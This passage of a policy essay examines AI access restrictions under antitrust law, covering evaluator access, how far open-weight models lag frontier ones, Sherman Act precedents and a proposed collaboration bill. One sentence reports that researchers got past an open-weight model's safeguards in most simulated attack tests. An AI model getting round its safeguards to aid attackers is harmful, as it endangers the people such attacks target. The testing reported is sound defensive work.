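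Delaying publication can also be justified. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay of a few weeks would be sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit. It would be much harder to justify for a finding that a company had overstated its safety record, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

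### How unchecked claims help an incumbent

A limit on evaluators can help an incumbent even if every rival remains free to sell its own model. Suppose a hospital is choosing between Anthropic and a start-up whose model better resists attempts to extract patient records. If no outsider has tested both models in the same way, the hospital has little reason to believe the start-up and will probably choose the better-known company. The start-up can invite an evaluator to test its own model, but the hospital would still lack comparable results for Anthropic's.

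Buyers can still compare much of what they pay for. Cognition's programming test, for example, covered models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. An ordinary customer account is much less useful for checking how securely a company stores its model or how it supervises the systems it uses internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, investors and insurers need reliable ways to check companies' claims about these practices, but most outside assessments rely on public information and products.

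Private documents can also give a different impression from public ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may well have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it, which nobody with only an ordinary account could have discovered.

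Unchecked claims also make other restrictions harder to judge. Anthropic's filter on frontier development, for example, is easier to defend if Anthropic has better safeguards than its rivals, but outsiders can confirm that it does only if they can examine both Anthropic's safeguards and its rivals'.

### Which reasons need a refusal

An evaluator depends on the specific model it is evaluating as completely as Mylan depended on Celgene's drug. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra cannot show whether Fable 5.2 is safe. Academics who study language models in general depend less on any one company because they can often use an open-weight model instead.

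The developer has nearly complete control over unreleased models and internal documents. It has less control over a public model, because thousands of people can test the model and compare results. The developer can still close the accounts of anyone who breaks its terms.

Developers have real safety reasons to limit access, but most of these reasons justify setting conditions rather than refusing. To prevent leaks, a company can use confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of which files a tester opened. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on such terms. But refusing to send the weights to a tester's own computers is usually justified, because the company might never recover a stolen copy and the tester can do nearly all the same work on the company's systems.

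A dishonest tester could use a model without safeguards to plan an attack. But Anthropic already gives approved security firms a model with fewer limits, so it would need a reason other than misuse to refuse an evaluator that had passed similar checks.

Confidential methods are harder to protect. The probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal details of its size and design, and an evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas between them. METR, for example, now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Separate teams and waiting periods before staff change jobs would reduce this risk. A company may also need to withhold some training details that matter little to the safety question.

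A company's staff can support only so many evaluators working inside it, so it has to turn some away. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access and detailed reports at least every quarter, which would take far more staff time than a six-week pilot. But a shortage of staff is a poor reason to deny researchers a safe harbour or higher usage limits, because neither requires much supervision.

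RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) drew on 39 experts, some from frontier laboratories, to match each type of access with its risks and ways to reduce them. If a law gave testers a right to access, the paper could help a regulator review an evaluator's precautions, as the FDA reviewed Mylan's.

Charnock and colleagues also mention the risk to developers' reputations if worrying behaviour becomes public. No security measure can remove that risk, because informing the public is part of the evaluator's job. If a company still refuses access after an evaluator has accepted every reasonable precaution, the refusal is more likely due to fear of the findings than fear of a leak.

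## Measuring whether rivals have been held back

The last two of the five questions, substitutes and delay, concern how a restriction affects rivals, whatever the company's reasons for it. If restrictions hold rivals back, the market should show some sign of it: followers falling further behind the leaders, fewer new developers, prices that rise or stop falling, or customers who find it hard to switch. The evidence is fairly good on whether followers are falling further behind, and patchier on the other signs.

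### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. A researcher takes an open-weight model's score on a test, finds the date when a closed model first scored as high, and counts the days between the two results.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag as of 3 December, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

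The lag depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by a day each day, and it will drop again when a better open-weight model comes out. Lags at release also show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. A single measurement taken after a new restriction is therefore weak evidence of whether the restriction worked.

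The lag is longer in hacking. The research group Epoch AI keeps a separate index for cybersecurity. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model on this index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which put it six to seven months behind. Some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

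In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute combined two kinds of test to get its range of four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute gives the second result less weight because it had fewer networks to test on. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

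### One model, several lags

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags vary widely with the method used. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, put it 2.2 months behind. AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind, based on nine tests in five fields.

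Part of the difference is probably due to two of the nine tests using questions that developers could not have seen. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and raise a model's score without making it much better. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones. If this pattern still holds, public rankings make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, and could hide harm that a restriction has caused.

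A general ranking can also hide a weakness in one field. Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to Interconnects. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed 17 steps of the simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It also failed in all 41 attempts to write an exploit that could run an attacker's own code, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20.

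Extrapolating from trends is no more reliable. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) extended a line through past scores on that index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, though on a different index.

In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

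| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
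| CAISI, 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 only | About 8 months |

These lags put a rough upper limit on how long restrictions have delayed the best open-weight developer. Unless it would otherwise have overtaken the leaders, the delay cannot exceed the whole gap, which is about three months on Raschka's measure and perhaps eight to ten on private tests. Many followers would trail the leaders even with free access to every model, because they have fewer chips and less money. The limit does not apply to weaker rivals, and start-ups that gave up have no scores to compare.

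### Entrants, prices and customers

Many companies develop AI models. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three companies at the frontier and China has dozens of strong contenders. Interconnects counts four substantial sellers of closed models and many more developers of open-weight models.

A market with many developers can still be dominated by a few. Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, that OpenAI and Anthropic have become the two most important AI companies in the world. They cite more than 900 million users for ChatGPT and a forecast of over $13 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2025. Sales figures exaggerate the leaders' share of use, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may pay the developer nothing.

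Prices have fallen steeply for any given level of ability. AISI calculated that, on hacking tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro ($12.50 versus $0.28). The price of the most capable models has fallen more slowly. Fable 5.2 costs 20 percent less per token than Fable 5 did five months earlier.

An access restriction could cost customers money even while every price in the market was falling. A leader can charge a high price until a follower offers something equally good, and a restriction that delays the follower lets the leader charge that price for longer.

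Many customers can switch to open-weight models for routine work. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that these models were gaining business users because the leading models were too expensive. An investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, said that cheaper models could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models took about 4.4 months to match the length of task that closed models could handle. Customers whose tasks are still too long for open models have to pay the leader's price or wait.

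### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Some scholars expect AI to become concentrated even without restrictions. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of production and the companies would make the quantities Q₁ and Q₂, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of such a market. Training a model costs far more than answering a question, so the average cost per answer falls as a company gains customers. More customers also supply more data, which can improve the model and attract more customers.

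Goldstein and Salib argue that the market has room for several companies because training costs are small compared with demand. By their rough figures, a company might spend $1 billion on training a model and $5 billion on running it, and earn over $10 billion. They also think that customer data has lost much of its value, because models now improve mainly by practising on problems with answers that a computer can check. Customers who prefer different models for different work may also keep paying more than one company.

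Their main argument is that followers catch up cheaply. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. Ability also rises slowly with computing power, so a slightly weaker model costs much less to train. DeepSeek's V3 was better than GPT-4 but cost about $5 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4.

The halving rate supports this argument less than it might seem to. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $600 million six months later. The DeepSeek comparison covers more than a year and a half, and the $5 million leaves out earlier research, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. They reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now build on DeepSeek's. Followers evidently save a lot of money by learning from those ahead of them, and no-compete clauses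 and distillation limits try to prevent that learning. The essay gives good reasons to expect competition as long as followers can keep learning, but doesn't show what would happen if they couldn't.

It also does not analyse chips or cloud computing, though it concedes that those markets look more concentrated. A new developer usually has to rent computing power, often from a company that makes its own models or has invested in a competitor. Goldstein and Salib point out that Microsoft does not own OpenAI outright and often quarrels with it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both overtook Google despite Google's money and computers. But a cloud company can give one developer earlier or cheaper access to chips without owning it.

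Models kept for internal use are a bigger problem for the theory, because a company's researchers may already be using something better than its customers can buy. Anthropic privately estimated that AI had nearly doubled the pace of its research. If a leader's pace doubled for a year while a follower three months behind gained nothing from AI, the leader would make 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower 12. The gap would grow from three months' worth to 15. Published lags have shown no such growth so far, probably in part because followers use AI in their research too.

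Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power is useful because temporary profits reward companies for inventing things. They would leave the industry's structure alone for now. This is a reasonable case against controlling prices or running AI companies like utilities. It is a weaker defence of access restrictions, because it depends on followers ending those profits quickly.

### What three months could be worth

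Consider a hypothetical laboratory that earns $12 billion a year. Half of this depends on having a better model than anyone else, and customers would take that half elsewhere as soon as a rival caught up. If a restriction delays the rival by d months, the laboratory keeps

$12 billion × 0.5 × d / 12

This comes to $500 million a month, or $1.5 billion over three months. The share that depends on the lead is the least certain number in the calculation, and it can't be found in public figures. If that share were a quarter and the restriction added only one month to the lead, the gain would be $250 million.

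The hypothetical brand drug from the earlier calculation kept about $67 million a month on sales of $1 billion. With $12 billion in sales, it would keep $800 million a month, so each month of delay is worth less to the AI company relative to its size. The AI company also has higher costs than a brand drug company, which spends comparatively little on making each extra pill. If running the model uses up half of revenue, as in Goldstein and Salib's rough figures, the $1.5 billion shrinks to $750 million before research and other expenses.

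The drug company can also benefit for years from one refusal, because the generic maker has to copy that particular drug. An AI company's lead lasts only until rivals match its model, so to stay ahead it has to keep releasing better models and restricting access to them.

Even so, the gain could easily exceed what a restriction costs. At Fable 5.2's prices, ten trillion tokens of the distillers' traffic that Anthropic turned away would have brought in at most $400 million, which is less than the hypothetical laboratory would gain from one month.

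### Why the measures can mislead

Every published lag is measured between models that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company held back its best model for six months, the public gap could shrink while its real lead grew.

A short lag can also mean that rivals are getting around a restriction. According to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. If that is right, we can infer little from a three-month lag about what the restrictions would do if everyone obeyed them. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) thought that distillation was not the only explanation, and the article itself emphasises efficiency.

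tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the abilities that Chinese companies developed themselves from those they owe to the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage, for example. They want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Anyone judging a restriction has to ask a similar question: what would the gap be without it? Nobody can observe that market.

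The effect of blocking a rival is easier to measure for drugs than for AI. Generics have replaced hundreds of brand drugs, so Brill could use those cases to estimate how far prices would fall if a blocked generic entered the market. AI has no such record, but three imperfect comparisons are possible.

One way to test whether restrictions hold rivals back is to compare how far they lag in skills that companies restrict heavily and in skills they don't. Rivals lag further behind in hacking than in general ability, as one would expect if filters and vetting were slowing them down. However, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture, a skill no company restricts, so the longer lag in hacking may have nothing to do with access.

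Another comparison is between rivals that probably obey the terms and rivals accused of evading them. Amazon's Ergo was nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon, as an American company, has more to fear from a lawsuit. But these are only two models, and Amazon may have started later or tried less hard.

The most useful comparison may be between the periods before and after Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation this autumn. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models' lag could grow to as much as nine months. Ahmed attributes this to export controls on chips as well as the crackdown on distillation, so a longer lag would not show which had caused it. An unchanged lag would be easier to interpret, because it would suggest that followers did not need the answers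 of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Anthropic could produce better evidence. Its reviews for Red Team Access have been slow, so some qualified security firms get access weeks before others. If the order of admission is roughly arbitrary, a researcher could compare the flaws found and contracts won by firms admitted early with those of similar firms still waiting. This would measure the effect of exclusion much more directly than any index.

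### Substitutes and delay for each restriction

| Restriction | What a rival can use instead | Time it appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| No-compete terms and the filter on AI development | Open-weight models with suitable licences | Unknown, probably well under three months for a large laboratory |
| Distillation limits | Open-weight teachers, paid experts, its own data | Unknown, but clearer in 2027 |
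| Vetted access | OpenAI's programmes, then GLM-5.3 | Weeks for most security firms |
| Licensing and review | Nothing, if permission is compulsory | 13 days for GPT-5.6 and 18 for Fable 5 |
| Evaluator limits | Nothing, for tests of a particular model | Lag estimates cannot detect it |

The estimate for the first row follows from the lag. A laboratory that cannot use Fable for its research can use an open-weight model about as good as Fable was three months ago. Its engineers then have a somewhat weaker assistant, but they lose less than three months of work. A company that builds apps has a worse substitute if its customers insist on Claude.

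Government reviews are the easiest to measure because they start and end on known dates. So far they have mostly delayed incumbents and the customers who build on their models. Limits on evaluators make it harder for a rival to prove that its model is safer, but sales lost for that reason would not show up in estimates of how far rivals lag.

The timing for vetted access is clearer now than when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic in September, reported that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. The US government had published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Security firms outside Glasswing could therefore use an open-weight model of nearly the same strength at least 19 days before they could apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programme.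 Attackers could use it too, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Glasswing members' head start and much of the public's protection both ended about five months after they began.

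## Choosing a route under existing antitrust law

A security firm that loses five months to an access restriction may want to sue the AI company. No US law requires AI developers to supply their competitors, so the firm would have to rely on general antitrust law. Its chances depend heavily on whether one company refused it access or several agreed to refuse it, because the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, treats these situations differently.

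| | One company acts alone | Several companies agree |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the Sherman Act | Section 2 | Section 1 |
| Power the plaintiff must show | A monopoly, or a dangerous chance of one | Usually some market power, but not a monopoly |
| Reasons that can justify a refusal | Most ordinary business reasons | Benefits to competition, with little room for safety alone |
| Hardest thing to prove | Monopoly power | The agreement |

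To prove an agreement between companies, a plaintiff needs evidence beyond similar behaviour, such as messages between them or conduct that would make no commercial sense unless the others joined in. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all forbid customers to build rival models, but each could have decided this independently.

### When one company refuses

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by improperly excluding competitors. The best precedent for a rival that a monopolist refuses to deal with is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company demanded a bigger share of the revenue, then ended the arrangement. It would not even sell the smaller company lift tickets at full retail price. The smaller company's market share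 fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent in four years, and the Supreme Court upheld its award of $7.5 million.

The Court limited *Aspen Skiing* in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which a customer complained that Verizon gave rival telephone companies poor access to its local network. Verizon shared the network only because a 1996 law compelled it to. The Court ruled for Verizon and described *Aspen Skiing* as near the outer limit of liability. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment, make judges set prices and terms, and help competitors collude. It also saw less need for antitrust law where a regulator already supervised access. That last point helps an AI plaintiff a little, since no regulator supervises access to Claude or ChatGPT.

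Appeals courts have mostly read the exception narrowly since then. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Microsoft had withdrawn programming interfaces that Novell's word processor needed to work well with Windows 95. The court required proof that Microsoft had given up short-term profit to drive out a competitor. Microsoft won because the evidence suggested it expected to make more money straight away by favouring its own software.

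The federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, set out three conditions in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020):

- The company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement.
- Its only conceivable purpose was to sacrifice short-term gains for larger profits later, once it had excluded competitors.
- It already sells the same product to other, similar customers.

A Chicago court was more generous that year in *Viamedia v. Comcast*, reviving a claim against Comcast and holding that a judge should not normally accept a company's business reasons before hearing evidence. The New Jersey judge in Mylan's suit also let a claim proceed, although Celgene had never sold Mylan samples. Where a rival sues can therefore determine whether it gets to see the company's internal records.

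### A no-compete cut-off and a rejected application

OpenAI could have met two of the three *Qualcomm* conditions when Anthropic cut it off in 2025. It had been a paying customer, and Anthropic was selling the same access to many other companies. The condition about purpose would have been much harder to meet, because Anthropic could point to a breach of its terms and a wish not to help a competitor test its next model. In Windsurf's case, Anthropic could also cite a shortage of computing capacity. A company that can sell the same capacity to someone else sacrifices little by refusing one customer.

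A company acting alone can often defend a refusal to provide access on commercial grounds without relying on safety, so a court may never need to decide whether its safety claim is true.

A start-up that applies for vetted access and never gets it is in a weaker position than Windsurf, because it has no earlier arrangement with the AI company. It could argue that the company supplies similar firms, as Mylan argued that Celgene supplied researchers, but that would probably not be enough in California.

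A customer could also challenge the no-compete clause, since it is an agreement between the AI company and its customer. A group of states challenged a similar rule at Facebook, which had barred developers from using its platform to copy its core features. In 2023 an appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of their case. Most of the claims failed because the states had waited too long, but the court also found that the ban was not an unlawful restraint. Companies that forbid customers to use their products to compete with them have therefore done well in court so far. A clause that stopped customers from buying a competitor's model would be much more vulnerable.

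### Why market power is the main obstacle

Even a refusal with no good reason is lawful under Section 2 if the company has no monopoly and little prospect of one. Courts in California generally look for a market share of at least 65 percent, along with barriers that keep competitors from taking the company's customers. The plaintiff therefore has to define the market, and will want to define it narrowly.

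The usual test asks whether a company that controlled every product in the proposed market could profitably raise prices by a small amount, often 5 percent. If t is the price rise and m is the profit margin on each sale, both as fractions of the original price, the company loses money once it loses more than this share of its sales:

L = t / (t + m)

Suppose Anthropic keeps half of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models. For a 5 percent price increase, L is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 percent. If more than 9 percent of Claude's sales would move to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model, Claude is not a market of its own. Many programmers can change models by editing a few lines of code, so a loss that large is plausible. The test can mislead if the company already charges a monopoly price, because customers may then be ready to leave over a further increase even though the company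 has substantial market power.

A plaintiff could instead propose a market for models that can carry out expert-level hacking. Anthropic may have had that market almost to itself in April 2026, but OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks. Courts look for lasting market power, so a lead of a few weeks or months is weak support for a monopoly claim. The argument would be stronger if one company stayed well ahead for years, or if customers had built so much around its model that switching became very expensive.

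Delay also hurts the plaintiff. Mylan's case lasted five years, while the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the leading models. A judge can order a company to resume supply before trial, but only if the plaintiff shows that it will probably win. A rival that an AI company refuses to supply should therefore look for another supplier before suing.

### When companies refuse together

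Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, as "per se" violations, without examining their effects. For most others, courts use the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it also has benefits for competition, and if they do, the plaintiff can show that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

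An agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone is a group boycott, and courts may judge it under either the per se rule or the rule of reason. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) reserved automatic condemnation mostly for groups that have market power or control something their competitors need. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to cut off the same coding start-up for breaking one company's no-compete clause, the start-up would have a far better case than Windsurf would have had against Anthropic. It could show that the agreement had closed off its alternatives and would not have to prove that any of the three had a monopoly.

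The companies would probably say that the start-up was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

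This makes safety a weak defence, though it still has some use. The Court accepted that professional rules can promote competition, for example by preventing deception. AI companies could likewise publish a common safety test that helps customers choose between models. They would face much greater legal risk if they agreed to stop selling to anyone whose model failed it.

Another appeals-court ruling made it somewhat easier to defend a boycott on safety grounds. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, chiropractors complained that the association had organised a boycott of them. In 1983 the court allowed the association to argue that it was protecting patients, provided that its concern was genuine, reasonable and its main motive, and that no less restrictive measure would do. The association eventually lost because it had not shown that, for instance, a public education campaign would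 have been inadequate. An AI company that boycotted a start-up would face the same difficulty if it could have checked the start-up's safeguards instead.

### Designing a shared access programme

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's own programme, so a firm left out of it would normally have to bring a claim against a company acting alone, which is the difficult kind. That would change if the firm could show that a partner such as CrowdStrike had helped decide which of its own competitors could join.

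Suppose instead that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set up a joint programme, and each agrees to refuse any security firm that either of the others rejects. This could save applicants from three sets of checks, and the companies might admit more firms if they shared the cost of vetting. But a single mistaken rejection would shut a firm out of all three companies' models.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners* (1961). A manufacturer alleged that a trade association had denied its gas burner a seal of approval after tests that its competitors had influenced, and that gas companies had then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott.

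Published criteria and independent appeals make vetting fairer, and would also lower the legal risk of a joint programme. The companies could lower that risk further by barring security firms from voting on their competitors' applications, and by deciding independently whether to supply each applicant. They could still share evidence that an applicant had lied about its identity, as long as they did not agree with each other to refuse that applicant.

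### Sharing evidence about distillation

The laboratories already have a reason to exchange information, because a distiller blocked by Anthropic can move to OpenAI and each company sees only the activity on its own systems. Useful evidence includes account details, network addresses and hashed prompts, which are codes that let companies find matching requests without revealing the text.

Courts usually judge information exchanges between competitors under the rule of reason. Sharing evidence of fraud seems unlikely to harm competition much, but sharing prices, planned release dates or the names of honest customers could help companies coordinate. An agreement on how to act on the evidence would raise further questions.

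Just Security reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has discussed how to identify distillation. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter it. Those concerns grew after late 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

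Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Either can take months, which is too slow for stopping an attack in progress but workable for setting up a permanent system to share evidence or vet customers. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

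### What the collaboration bill would protect

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to remove much of this uncertainty. The bill would create two exemptions from antitrust law. One would let companies share information and assistance on certain AI security risks, including weapons development, loss of human control, and distillation by China and three other countries. The other would let them agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or testing of AI.

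The bill has several safeguards:

- Companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, so other aims can play no more than an insubstantial part.
- They have to prove this themselves if someone sues.
- A company that receives information must have internal controls that limit its use for other purposes.
- Companies must notify the Justice Department in writing before they begin a joint delay or limit.
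- The Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct that falls outside the exemption, or conduct likely to increase AI security risks overall.

These safeguards are much stronger for sharing information than for joint restrictions. The bill states that the information exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation or boycotts, but it does not say this about agreements to delay or limit AI. The companies would still have to prove that their purpose was security. That should rule out an open price-fixing deal, but a boycott with a plausible safety reason is harder to rule out.

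For example, Anthropic and OpenAI could agree to offer their next models only to 200 approved companies for six months, to slow distillation by Chinese laboratories. They would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval or an end date. A security start-up outside the 200 could sue, but the bill would keep the notice from the public and restrict its use to the Attorney General's cases, so the start-up might struggle to see it. If the companies proved their purpose, the Attorney General could stop them by showing that the arrangement increased security risks, but not by showing that it harmed competition more than it helped security.

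An earlier proposal from Representative Bob Latta, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, covered the exchange of information to coordinate strategies for delay. The July bill also covers the agreements themselves.

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google and several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists no later action. Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

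The proposal is modelled on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. In February, Congress extended that law only until the end of September, Cybersecurity Dive reported. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* that in November banks, utilities and other industries were asking lawmakers to extend the law's protections through 2035.

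### The suit over pacing the frontier

The laboratories' discussions about slowing down have already led to a lawsuit. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development while they improved safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now called SpaceXAI, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

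The subscribers allege that the companies illegally agreed to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*) and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paid subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They also allege that the coordination began months before the essay (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). The case appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling on the claims.

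The public statements are useful evidence, but they only show support for an idea. The subscribers will need to show that the companies committed to carrying it out, perhaps through private messages or matching decisions to postpone models. The subscribers are sensible not to object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, since the law generally protects that kind of lobbying.

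Plaintiffs will also have to prove a loss. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two months after the essay, at a lower price than Fable 5, so they would need to show that an even better or cheaper model would otherwise have arrived. If they could prove an agreement to slow development, though, the companies would be in serious legal difficulty, because such an agreement resembles a limit on output, which courts may condemn without weighing its benefits. *Professional Engineers* would also weaken any defence based on safety.

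Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California judge has dismissed the antitrust claim in another case brought by ChatGPT users. That case is a poor guide to this one because it concerned Microsoft's alleged insistence that OpenAI use its cloud service, not an agreement among competing laboratories.

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Those steps carry much less antitrust risk than an agreed slowdown, since each company can take them without competing less. The President's signature would not protect the companies if they went further, because informal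 government approval does not create an antitrust exemption.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think the companies needed to wait for one. AI companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

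Supporters of an exemption argue that if one laboratory spends three more months testing a model, another can take its customers, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer to wait. In a Just Security commentary, people who had developed an earlier version of the proposal make this case for the bill. They argue that official guidance would not be enough because it cannot stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The subscribers' suit, filed within a week of Amodei's essay, supports that point.

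Opponents doubt the companies' motives and the need for a new law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves.

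The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were less hostile to cooperation, but most opposed a formal exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name them. Many wanted agency guidance, which would be easier to change than a statute. One warned that industries had often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent agencies from trading competition for safety at all, and did not want them to try. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, which would also solve the careful company's problem, because its competitors would have the same legal duty to test.

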